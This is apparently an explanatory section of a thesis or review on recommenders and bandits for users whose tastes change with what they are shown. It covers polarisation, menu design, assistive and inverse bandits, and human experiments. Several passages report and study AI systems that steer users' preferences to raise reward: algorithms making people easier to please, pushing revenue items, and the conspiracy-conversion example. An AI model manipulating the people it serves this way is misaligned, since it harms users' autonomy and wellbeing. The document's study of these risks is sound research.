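Suppose there are two items, sport $(1,0)$ and politics $(0,1)$, and a reader whose taste is 0.4 for sport and 0.6 for politics. Let $a=4$, $\beta_t = 1/(2t+2)$ and the ridge penalty be 1, and leave out the noise. Both estimates start at zero, so the first choice is a coin toss. This is what happens if the page shows sport three times in a row:

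| Round | Chance of showing sport | Reward | New estimate for sport | New taste for sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 83% | | | |

The first coin toss is enough to reverse the reader's order of preference. The reader then gives sport higher rewards, which makes the page more likely to show it again. In this example, the probability of three sports stories in a row is 27 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if $a=1$ and 12.5 per cent if the choice were purely random.

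### Where tastes settle

To find the long-run outcome, the thesis replaces each random step with its average. This gives a deterministic approximation:

$$\dot\theta = M(\psi-\theta),\qquad \dot\psi=\rho\Big(\sum_k \pi_k(\theta)\,w_k-\psi\Big).$$

The dots denote rates of change, and the matrix $M$ depends on how often the algorithm has shown each item. In the first equation, the estimate moves towards the user's taste, and in the second, the taste moves towards the average of the items shown. Because the steps shrink, the number of rounds grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each unit of time in these equations, so tastes may take a very long time to settle.

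At a resting point, the estimate equals the taste, and both equal the average of the items shown. The algorithm therefore ends up with an accurate estimate even though it wrongly assumed that the taste was fixed. The thesis proves that there is only one resting point if

$$a<\frac{2}{\lVert W\rVert^2},$$

where the columns of $W$ are the item features and $\lVert W\rVert$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector. For sport and politics, $\lVert W\rVert$ is 1 and the threshold is 2. Below it, every reader ends up liking the two topics equally, whatever they liked at first. Above it, readers can settle on either topic:

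| $a$ | Final taste for the favoured topic | Final taste for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

More exploitation can polarise users into groups that each prefer what the algorithm kept showing them. A user's initial taste and the algorithm's first few random choices affect which group the user joins.

When $a$ is above 2, the even split does not attract nearby tastes, although the thesis also states that every resting point does. The proof leaves out the effect of the estimate on what the algorithm shows. With $a=4$ and an accurate estimate, a reader whose taste for sport is 0.51 gets sport 52 per cent of the time, which pushes the taste further from 0.5.

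Below the threshold, there is guaranteed to be a single resting point, but there may also be only one above it. One simulation included a third item whose direction was halfway between the first two. The formula gives a threshold of 1 for this case, but tastes from three different starting points still converged with $a=7$ and ended up apart only with $a=8$.

Exploration also changes people's tastes in this model. If the page shows random stories, everyone's tastes move towards the average of the catalogue, and no value of $a$ leaves people's tastes unchanged.

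With many users, the algorithm describes each person with a list of numbers and learns weights that all users share. The thesis gives two conditions under which it can still learn everyone's tastes. One is that each list has as many numbers as there are users, which in effect gives each person separate weights. The other is that the lists satisfy a geometric condition, which a platform can meet by adding an extra entry of 1 to every list.

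Under the second condition, users' tastes can become identical, which makes them easy to learn. In a simulation of 100 users, about 70 came to prefer the same item when their lists were random, and all 100 did when the lists met the condition. Accurate estimates are therefore not evidence that a recommender has served people's original tastes.

People who rarely visit can also acquire someone else's tastes. In another simulation, two users had almost identical lists. When one of them made only 2 per cent of the visits, the algorithm didn't have enough data to tell them apart and gave both similar recommendations. It learned the difference when each made 49 per cent of the visits.

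All of these results depend on the assumption that people come to like what they see. In the model, nobody experiences satiation or reacts against a recommendation.

### How much recommendations change people

This effect is hard to measure in real users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that experiments on live platforms record real behaviour but are short and limited by the platforms' policies, while simulations can explore many possibilities but depend on their assumptions.

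*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* cites a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues of people who received film recommendations. The range of films recommended narrowed over time, and people who followed the recommendations had a positive experience. The narrowing fits the model, but it would also happen if the algorithm were gradually learning tastes that stayed fixed. The thesis also cites work by Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) on how the ratings of recommended products affect people's preferences when they consume those products. This work comes closer to showing a direct effect on liking, but it doesn't establish that the effect lasts.

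There is clearer evidence that language models can change opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another study they cite, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These results don't show how much a recommender changes people's tastes, because a list of headlines can't respond to a person's own arguments as a language model can.

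The effect is also probably small for some people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how choosing something can make people like it more, which happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A page full of politics is therefore unlikely to change the preferences of a lifelong football fan much, but it might affect someone who has just started reading the news. The model could represent the fan by giving $\beta_t$ a small value from the first visit.

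Researchers could test directly whether recommendations change preferences by randomly assigning people to different recommendations for several months, then asking everyone to rate the same new items. If the groups' ratings differed, the recommendations would be the likely cause.

### Menus for people whose tastes adapt

In Agarwal and Brown's menu model, the recommender takes its own influence into account. The person picks one of the $k$ items on a menu, with probability proportional to its current score. The score of item $i$ is $f_i(v)$, where $v$ is the discounted record of the person's past picks. The recommender is given the discount rate but has to learn the scores. Agarwal and Brown assume that every score stays above some minimum, so the person never loses all interest in an item. The recommender's reward for each item can change over time in any way.

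Because the person makes the final choice, the recommender can't bring about every mix of picks. Let $x_i$ be the share of picks it wants for item $i$. It calculates

$$\mu_i=\frac{k\,x_i/f_i(v)}{\sum_j x_j/f_j(v)},$$

and the mix is possible only if no $\mu_i$ exceeds 1. Suppose each menu has two topics and a reader's scores are 0.6 for sport, 0.3 for politics and 0.1 for arts. For equal shares, $\mu$ is 0.22, 0.44 and 1.33, so the mix is impossible. Even if arts appeared on every menu beside politics, the reader would choose it only 25 per cent of the time. If further reading changed the scores to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the value for arts would fall to 0.85 and equal shares would become possible.

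An algorithm's achievable regret depends on which mixes the benchmark includes. Suppose the person's memory covers about $T^c$ of the $T$ rounds. If the benchmark includes only mixes that are possible whatever the person remembers, and the scores change smoothly, regret grows no faster than about $T^{1-c/4}$. With a million rounds and $c=1/2$, this bound is about 178,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

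Competing with nearly every mix requires a stronger assumption, which is that familiarity increases liking. Each score must stay within a fixed factor of a simple increasing function of that item's share of the record. The regret bound is then of the order of

$$T^{1-c/2}+T^{(1+c)/2},$$

which is lowest at $c=1/2$, where it equals $T^{3/4}$. If memory is shorter, tastes move too quickly for the algorithm to measure them well. If it is longer, the algorithm can't shift them fast enough when the rewards change. Without some assumption of this kind, finding even an approximately best mix is computationally intractable in general, even if the algorithm knows exactly how tastes respond.

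These rewards may represent the platform's advertising revenue. When familiarity increases liking, the algorithm can lower its regret by increasing a person's taste for whatever earns the platform the most. Agarwal and Brown note that the algorithm may be able to persuade the person to pick the item that is best for the recommender in nearly every round. Low regret can therefore be a sign of successful influence, and it does not measure whether the person benefits.

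### Does a bandit have a reason to manipulate people?

An ordinary contextual bandit may choose an arm to learn about it, but it gives the arm no credit for making the reader easier to please later. It can still change the reader as a side effect, and some kinds of influence bring an immediate reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which attracts more clicks now but reduces trust in later recommendations. An algorithm that considers only the current round's reward has no incentive to avoid clickbait.

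Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners that consider only the present reward remain short-sighted in practice. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice. The rewards were these:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 but adds 1 to the next one. A recommender would face a similar choice if it could give up a click today to make a reader easier to please tomorrow. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should always defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

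The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, making random changes to the learners' settings. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner was still trained only on its present reward. A learner that keeps cooperating earns 0 per round, while one that keeps defecting earns −0.5, so selection favours the cooperators and restores the incentive to give up present reward for future reward.

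One epsilon-greedy learner, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, without any selection. It gave no weight to future rewards, which makes it essentially a bandit without context. Krueger and colleagues explain that an epsilon-greedy learner usually repeats its last action, so its experience is mostly of cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5. This can hide the fact that defecting would give a higher reward in any given round.

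They also simulated a news recommender, a small neural network that predicted clicks. Showing a user an article raised their interest in its topic, and users visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change at accuracies above 60 per cent and less at low accuracies.

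The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show how much they do. It shows that selecting among algorithms can increase the change even if no individual algorithm optimizes for it. A company could make a similar selection by running several versions of a bandit on separate groups of users for months and keeping the one with the most clicks. A version that made its users easier to please would have an advantage.

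One possible remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that any later benefit from its choices goes to another learner. This greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't work well in the news simulation. Retraining on recent data doesn't solve the problem, because the new data come from people the system has already influenced.

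### Whose preferences count?

If an algorithm changes someone's preferences, it is unclear which preferences to judge it by. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which the reward depends on the person's state of mind $m$ as well as on the situation $s$ and the action $a$. The same action in the same situation can therefore have different values, $R_m(s,a)$ and $R_{m'}(s,a)$, under two states of mind $m$ and $m'$. The action can also change the person's state of mind.

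In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one has a reward of −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that has a reward of 100. If doing nothing has a reward of 0, a system that maximizes total reward over three rounds does best by converting him, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A contextual bandit with accurate estimates would avoid the initial loss. But if it converted Bob by accident while exploring, the rewards would then favor showing him more conspiracy theories.

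Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of problems where a person has two possible states of mind, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person if doing so raises the long-run average reward. Planning only one round ahead avoids this but still permits clickbait.

They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences to serve:

| Preferences that count | Argument for | Main objection |
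|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | People's judgement improves with time | It ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Those the person had at the start | The system gains nothing by changing later preferences | It can lock people into old views |
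| Those the person would have had without the system | It leaves room for natural growth | The system can't help people to grow in other ways |
| Those at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | It rules out influence | The system may be able to do very little |
| Current ones, looking one round ahead | The system ignores future gains from influence | It still permits clickbait, and the system is less capable |
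| One set that the designer considers correct | It gives a clear standard | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | No version of the person is worse off | Often the only acceptable choice is to do nothing |

A contextual bandit chooses each action for its immediate reward and serves the person's current preferences. Adding the person's state of mind to the context would improve its predictions, but it wouldn't settle which preferences the algorithm should serve.

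Serving people's initial preferences can also change them for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps him writing because his earlier self would have approved.

An algorithm can also delay changes in people's preferences without steering them towards anything new. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant updates its estimate of the user's values at the rate $\lambda$ and pulls the values towards that estimate with strength $\alpha$. If the user is also adapting to a world that changes at a steady speed, and other people have no influence, the equations imply that the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind the world by $1+\alpha/\lambda$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and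 $\lambda=0.05$, the user falls five times as far behind as they would without the assistant. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, the factor drops to 1.4.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes basing decisions on a weighted combination of past, present and expected future preferences. This avoids relying entirely on the preferences of one stage of life, but someone has to choose the weights. If future preferences count and the system can influence them, it also has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

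The equations alone can't determine whether a change is good. If Bob's example involved exercise classes that he hated at first and later loved, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be very cautious or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should regulate how AI systems shape preferences over time. One of their conditions is that people should endorse the changes on reflection. But Bob might endorse his conversion after reflecting on it as a believer, so applying this condition requires a way to tell when a person's reflection is free of the influence being judged.

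## People who are still finding out what they like

Most preference learning also assumes that people already know what they like and choose it, apart from random mistakes. Chan and colleagues call such a person *noisily optimal*. In their simplest version, the person picks the best arm with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random arm otherwise. A more common version, which Tan and colleagues discuss under the name Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing option $c$ proportional to

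$$e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]},$$

where $U$ is the option's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. At $\beta=0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best option. With two options of known utility and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. In both versions, a mistake in one round has no effect on the next. Mistakes therefore average out, and the option a person chooses most often is the one they like best.

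When people are still learning what they like, their mistakes don't average out. Suppose a listener knows that a familiar podcast satisfies them half the time, and tries a new one that would satisfy them 70 per cent of the time. They stay with the new podcast as long as it has satisfied them at least half the time, and otherwise go back to the familiar one for good. They have a 43 per cent chance (0.3/0.7) of giving up the better podcast, and most listeners who give it up do so after one bad episode.

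An algorithm might then record 49 choices of the familiar podcast and one of the new one. With $\beta=1$, it would estimate that the familiar podcast's utility is higher by $\ln 49$, or about 3.9 units. Further choices of the familiar podcast would make it more confident, even though all 49 resulted from one disappointing episode.

An ordinary contextual bandit doesn't have to assume that the person chose well if its reward measures enjoyment. But when the reward is a click, a reader who is finding out whether they like opera reviews produces the same reward as one who loves them.

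### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues distinguish between watching a learner and helping one. In the *inverse bandit*, an observer tries to work out the rewards from only the arms a person picks. The *assistive bandit* adds a robot that can act.

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms played so far and the rewards they brought.
2. The robot observes the suggestion, but not the reward from any round, and plays either that arm or another.
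3. The person sees which arm the robot played and experiences its reward.

Unlike a contextual bandit, the robot has no context and sees no reward, so it can learn what the person likes only from the person's suggestions. However, it can give the person experiences they wouldn't have sought. If someone organising a desk asks for the lamp on the right, the robot can put it on the left and let them find out how that feels.

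Helping a noisily optimal person is easy, because the robot can simply play the arm they have suggested most often. If the person suggests arm $i$ with probability $f_i$ and the best arm with probability $f_*$, the robot's total expected regret is at most

$$\sum_{i\ne *}\frac{\mu_*-\mu_i}{(\sqrt{f_*}-\sqrt{f_i})^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the expected reward of arm $i$. The proof shows that the chance of a worse arm leading the count falls exponentially with the number of suggestions. Suppose there are four arms, the person suggests the best one 62.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 12.5 per cent, and the others are worse by 0.2. The bound is then 3.1, however many rounds there are. An ordinary bandit algorithm can't achieve this, because its regret must keep growing at least as fast as $\log T$.

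Helping someone who is still learning what they like is at least as hard as an ordinary bandit problem, because the person's suggestions can't contain more information about the arms than the rewards they are based on.

### Which learners a robot can help

Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can help anyone who most often suggests the arm with the best average so far. Their robot tries every arm on a schedule that becomes sparser but never ends, and otherwise plays the arm the person has suggested most. With two arms, it could try one in rounds 1, 9, 25 and so on, and the other in rounds 4, 16, 36 and so on. These trials take up 100 of the first 10,000 rounds but only 1,000 of the first million. The person keeps gaining experience of both arms, so the averages they see approach the true values. They come to suggest the better arm most often, and regret is therefore sublinear.

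Copying the most frequent suggestion without these trials can fail permanently. Suppose the podcast listener has gone back to the familiar podcast, and the robot plays it because the listener has suggested it most often. The listener learns nothing more about the new podcast, so they keep suggesting the familiar one and the robot keeps playing it indefinitely. Chan and colleagues proved that a greedy learner and a copying robot have a positive probability of getting stuck like this when one arm has a known value and the other doesn't.

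A person who learns badly alone can be easier to help. Someone who follows *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats the last arm if they liked it and otherwise switches to another at random. If two arms satisfy this person 80 and 40 per cent of the time, they spend a quarter of their rounds on the worse arm, however long they continue. But if the robot knows the rule, each suggestion reveals whether the person liked what it last played:

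| Round | Person suggests | Robot plays | Person's hidden reward | Next suggestion | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | A | A was liked |
| 2 | A | B | 0 | C | B was disliked |
| 3 | C | A | 1 | A | A was liked |
| 4 | A | C | 1 | C | C was liked |

In round 3 the person suggests C without having tried it, so a robot would be wrong to take the suggestion as a sign of liking. A robot that decodes the suggestions recovers every reward, so it can run any ordinary bandit algorithm and achieve the lowest possible regret. The same would be true if the person ignored the arms and pressed one button for "liked" and another for "disliked". This is a good argument for asking people to rate what they have just tried.

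How much a robot can help depends on how much the person's suggestions reveal about which arm is best. Chan and colleagues proved that for the robot to pick a wrong arm with probability at most $f$, the suggestions must contain at least $(1-f)\log_2 N-1$ bits of information about which of the $N$ arms is best. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the minimum is 0.8 bits with four arms and 8 bits with 1,024. In their simulations, strategies whose first five suggestions revealed more about the best arm tended to have lower regret with assistance (correlation −0.82).

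### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues simulated problems with four arms and 50 rounds, with each arm's chance of success drawn at random between 0 and 1. The robot was a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds, and they trained a separate one for each of five learning strategies the simulated person might use. UCL is a noisy variant of UCB that researchers have used to model human choices, and the Gittins index is close to the best possible strategy without help. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with no assistance.

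| Person's strategy | Robot trained for that strategy | Robot trained for epsilon-greedy | Robot trained for a noisily optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| UCL | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A robot with the right model helped every learner except the one using the Gittins index, which had little room for improvement. With the robot's help, the win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best strategy achieved without help. A robot that ignored learning harmed four of the five learners.

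A robot that recognises someone is learning can still lower their reward if it has the wrong idea of how they learn. A robot trained to help a learner who uses the Gittins index lowered the reward of every learner except UCL. The robot trained for epsilon-greedy helped all four learners who had much to gain, so assuming epsilon-greedy may be a reasonable default when a designer doesn't know how someone learns.

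Mistaking a learner for an expert also distorts what an observer infers. For three of the five strategies, an observer who assumed the learner's choices were noisily optimal had, on average, a worse estimate of the rewards after seeing five choices than before seeing any.

In another version, the robot decided each round whether to play an arm itself or let the person choose. The trained robot first played a range of arms so the person could experience them, then watched what the person chose, and finally played the arm it judged best. The robot trained for a noisily optimal person skipped the first phase, since someone who already knows what they like gains nothing from trying the arms.

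No people took part in these simulations. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not follow any of these simple strategies, and suggest extending the model to include context.

### Recommending to people who explore

Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, study a system that recommends an arm in each round, which the user can accept or reject. They interpret each arm as a category of items. A user who accepts experiences the reward, but the system learns only that they accepted.

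The user keeps an average reward for each arm, with a margin of error on either side of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times they have accepted arm $i$, $n$ is their total number of acceptances, and $\alpha$ measures their willingness to explore. (The full model also multiplies $n$ by a factor for the user's changing confidence in the system.) They reject an arm only if its whole range lies below that of some other arm.

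Suppose $\alpha=1$ and a user has accepted crime dramas and documentaries 100 times each, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.4. The margin is 0.33, so the ranges overlap and the user still accepts documentaries. After 200 acceptances of each, the margin is 0.24, so the ranges no longer overlap and the user rejects documentaries. The earlier acceptances showed only that the user hadn't yet ruled documentaries out.

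Yao and colleagues' algorithm, BAIR, aims to identify the best arm with an error probability of at most $\delta$. It has two phases. In the first, it recommends one arm until the user rejects it, then moves to another, and repeats this until the user has enough experience. In the second, it recommends the remaining arm with the fewest acceptances, permanently removes any arm the user rejects, and returns the last arm left as the best.

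With $\alpha=1$, BAIR needs on the order of $1/\delta$ recommendations, whereas an algorithm that observes the rewards needs only on the order of $\log(1/\delta)$. BAIR needs more because it has to rely on the user's own standard of certainty. An algorithm that observes the rewards can require stronger evidence before it discards an arm, which increases the number of recommendations by only a logarithmic factor. But a user with little experience sometimes rejects the best arm after a few disappointing items, and BAIR can't detect the mistake.

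The probability that one of the user's $K$ ranges misses the true value is at most about $2K/n^\alpha$. To bring it below $\delta$, the user needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

acceptances, which is how long BAIR's first phase lasts. With five arms and $\alpha=1$, that is 100 acceptances for an error rate of 10 per cent and 10,000 for 0.1 per cent. Over the same range, $\log(1/\delta)$ only triples. More tolerant users shorten the first phase, but they take longer to reject inferior arms in the second.

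Yao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better. They constructed two problems with different best arms in which the user may give the same sequence of answers. Unless the user has accepted enough recommendations, the two sequences match too often for any system to reach the required accuracy.

In simulations with 1,000 random problems for each setting, BAIR found the best of 20 arms essentially every time when the permitted error rate was 1 per cent, after 4,017 recommendations on average. A leading algorithm that treated acceptances as ordinary rewards stopped after 3,223 but chose the wrong arm 5.3 per cent of the time. At ten recommendations a day, BAIR would need about 13 months, nearly all of it for the first phase. The result depends heavily on the user's rule, in which accepting anything makes the user more cautious about rejecting everything else.

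The follow-up *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds features, which brings the problem closer to a contextual dueling bandit. The system shows two items, and the user picks one using their current estimate of their own tastes. That estimate is accurate only for items similar to ones the user has tried. If the system shows few documentaries, the user can't judge them well and may reject a good one, which leads the system to show even fewer.

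The algorithm, RAES, keeps a region of possible tastes and uses the user's choices to rule out parts of it. Before relying on a choice, RAES checks whether the user has enough experience of such items. If not, it recommends items from the directions the user knows least. Its regret grows no faster than about $d^2T^{1/2+\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\gamma$ is larger for users who learn slowly or choose erratically. For a user who follows LinUCB, $\gamma$ is close to 0. Over a million rounds, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1/4 makes the bound about 32 times larger. At $\gamma = 1/2$ the bound is linear in $T$, so the system may never learn what the user would like.

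### Inferring what a learner believes

Exploration can also make people's preferences easier to infer. Someone who always chooses their favourite doesn't show how much they dislike the alternatives, but someone who is still learning usually gives up a very bad option sooner than a slightly inferior one. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) used this timing to recover the actual rewards from the choices of a single learner who follows a known UCB or elimination rule.

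The accuracy of an observer's estimates depends on how much the learner explores. Guo and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the average error for an arm is at least of the order of $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the expected number of times the learner tries it. Halving this limit for an inferior arm requires the learner to try it four times as often, which lowers the learner's reward. Timing also matters. If a learner tries everything for a fixed period and then commits to one arm, their choices show which arm did best but not by how much.

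*Inverse contextual bandits* add context and track how a learner's beliefs change. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) use a record of contexts and choices, without rewards, to infer both the true reward weights and the weights the decision-maker believed in at each moment. One of their algorithms assumes that the decision-maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. It alternates between filling in plausible values for the missing rewards and using them to improve its estimates of the true weights and the initial beliefs. The other algorithm assumes only that beliefs change smoothly.

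They applied the second algorithm to American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020, where the choice is which waiting patient gets an organ. In 2000, creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, were among the least important of eight features. Their importance rose after 2002, when a severity score that weights both heavily came into use. It fell as more patients received exceptions to the score, and rose again after exceptions were capped in 2015. The algorithm had no information about these events. But the changes may reflect doctors following new rules rather than discovering what matters, and it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

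Tests on simulated decision-makers compared the algorithms' estimates with known beliefs. When the decision-maker learned by Thompson sampling, the Bayesian algorithm had an average error of 0.140, compared with 0.206 for a standard method that assumes fixed knowledge. But it also had about half the standard method's error (0.120 against 0.252) when the decision-maker knew everything from the start, so some of its advantage must come from something other than modelling learning. The standard method's results also varied widely over the five runs.

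*IBCB* (2024) extends the approach to learners who update their beliefs only after each batch of choices. Even so, *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that inverse bandit problems have received much less attention than the design of bandit algorithms.

The newest work no longer tries to recover the true rewards. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, infer how much better the learner currently believes one arm to be than another. They study learners who choose at random with probabilities that depend on their beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. In one version, the learner chooses arm $a$ with probability

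$$q_a=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $\mu_a$ is now the believed reward, $\sigma_a$ is the learner's uncertainty, $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The uncertainty depends on how often the learner has tried each arm but not on the rewards, so an observer who knows the learner's starting uncertainty and the noise level can calculate it. Inverting the formula gives the believed gap between arms A and B:

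$$\mu_A-\mu_B=\sigma_A\Phi^{-1}(q_A)-\sigma_B\Phi^{-1}(q_B).$$

Suppose the uncertainties are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. The believed gap is 0.25 if the learner chooses A 80 per cent of the time, 0.70 at 99 per cent and 0.93 at 99.9 per cent. Telling 99 per cent from 99.9 per cent takes hundreds of choices, so the method stops working once the learner has settled on an arm.

The observer also needs to know the choice probabilities, which a single choice doesn't reveal. Petriconi and colleagues estimated these probabilities in simulations, using batches of 500 to 2,000 choices during which the learner's beliefs stayed fixed. A person is unlikely to choose that many times without learning anything. Petriconi and colleagues also point out that recovered beliefs could expose users' sensitive preferences.

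### Tests with people

Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, paired people with several AI agents on a bandit task. Some teams did better than either the person or the agent alone, but a better agent didn't always produce a better team. An agent slightly better than the person could greatly improve the person's results, while an equally good one could make them much worse. This supports Chan and colleagues' conclusion that skill at learning alone doesn't determine how well a team does.

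Pandya and colleagues also suggest that people may do better with an agent that explores the way they do. The later experiment with ten boxes and an algorithmic adviser offers little support for this.

In *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (2021), each participant chose a row in a two-by-two grid of slot machines while an AI agent chose the column. The agent saw only 40 per cent of the coins they won, so it was partly in the position of Chan and colleagues' robot, although it did observe some rewards. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues designed a robot that influences how a person learns to operate it by remote control. The person is learning about the robot rather than their own tastes.

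Experimenters know which slot machine pays the most on average, and it is the same one for every player, but nobody knows in advance which podcast or desk layout a particular person will come to like. To test whether a robot helps people find out what they like, researchers could let everyone try all the options for several weeks, record what each person finally prefers, and check whether people with the robot's help had reached that option sooner than people without it.
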